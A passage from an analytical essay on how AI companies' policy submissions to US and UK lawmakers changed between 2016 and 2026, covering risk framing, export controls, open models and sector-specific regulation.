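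Microsoft and Meta appeared on 25 February, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Three years after Milward's puzzlement, Microsoft's Ginny Badanes listed "loss of human control" among the dangers that the company's framework covers, along with chemical and biological risks, cyber operations and advanced autonomy. She thought such a disaster was unlikely but would be extremely serious. She asked for legal obligations on "high-impact and high-capability AI systems". Imposing obligations on systems because of their capability goes beyond regulating their uses.

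Rob Sherman of Meta was closer to Google's 2016 position. He called the extreme risks "remote" and said companies should also spend time on "here-and-now" ones. He expected AI to improve gradually, which would leave time to test it and build safeguards. But gradual progress can still be quick, as only eight months passed between a model first beating the AI Security Institute's small test network and two models beating its hardest one.

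Sherman also called Meta's open models a "glass box". Outsiders can certainly download and test them, but that doesn't solve the black box problem.

### Why the answers changed

New evidence about the technology best explains why companies raised new dangers. No model in 2016 could have helped anyone make a weapon, but by 2025 Anthropic had worrying test results. Companies also raised these dangers in both Washington and London, so they were not simply repeating one government's concerns.

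It doesn't explain why Google dropped discrimination, which nobody had solved. A better explanation is that Google adapted to its audience. OSTP asked about civil rights in 2023, but left them off its long list of suggested topics in 2025, which included risks and export controls. Ten months after leaving discrimination out in Washington, Google discussed it at length in London. The comparison isn't perfect, because the London committee asked about bias directly and Google sent its human-rights specialist.

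The change of president can't explain all of OpenAI's shift, however. In August 2024, while Joe Biden was still in office, the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill on safety precautions for the largest models, and argued that the federal government should make such rules. Altman's licensing agency would also have been federal, so OpenAI had not necessarily changed its mind about the states. It did reverse its position on federal oversight, from compulsory approval to a voluntary partnership.

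The companies' disagreements match their commercial interests. Google rents out computing power around the world and warned that export rules would burden American cloud providers. Meta and IBM release open models and opposed limits on them. Anthropic sells access to closed models and wanted stricter controls on chips. But a company that sincerely thought its models were dangerous would also keep them closed and ask for controls, so commercial interest and sincere belief would lead to the same submission.

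A company's requests are better evidence of conviction when its audience is unlikely to welcome them. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic praised much of the finished plan of July 2025 but still asked for strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. In 2026 it also warned that the risks could "sharpen considerably" if AI began to speed up its own development. Even so, rules that Anthropic can afford to follow might hurt its smaller rivals more.

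Google's preference for sector-specific rules hardly changed. It gave that advice under Barack Obama, Biden and Donald Trump, and to British parliamentarians under both Conservative and Labour governments. It gave the same advice when AI meant tools like spam filters and later when the company expected general AI. Since the advice stayed the same, neither changes of government nor new evidence can explain it. Google may think the advice is right. It also suits a company whose products reach almost every sector and which would rather not have one regulator for all of them.
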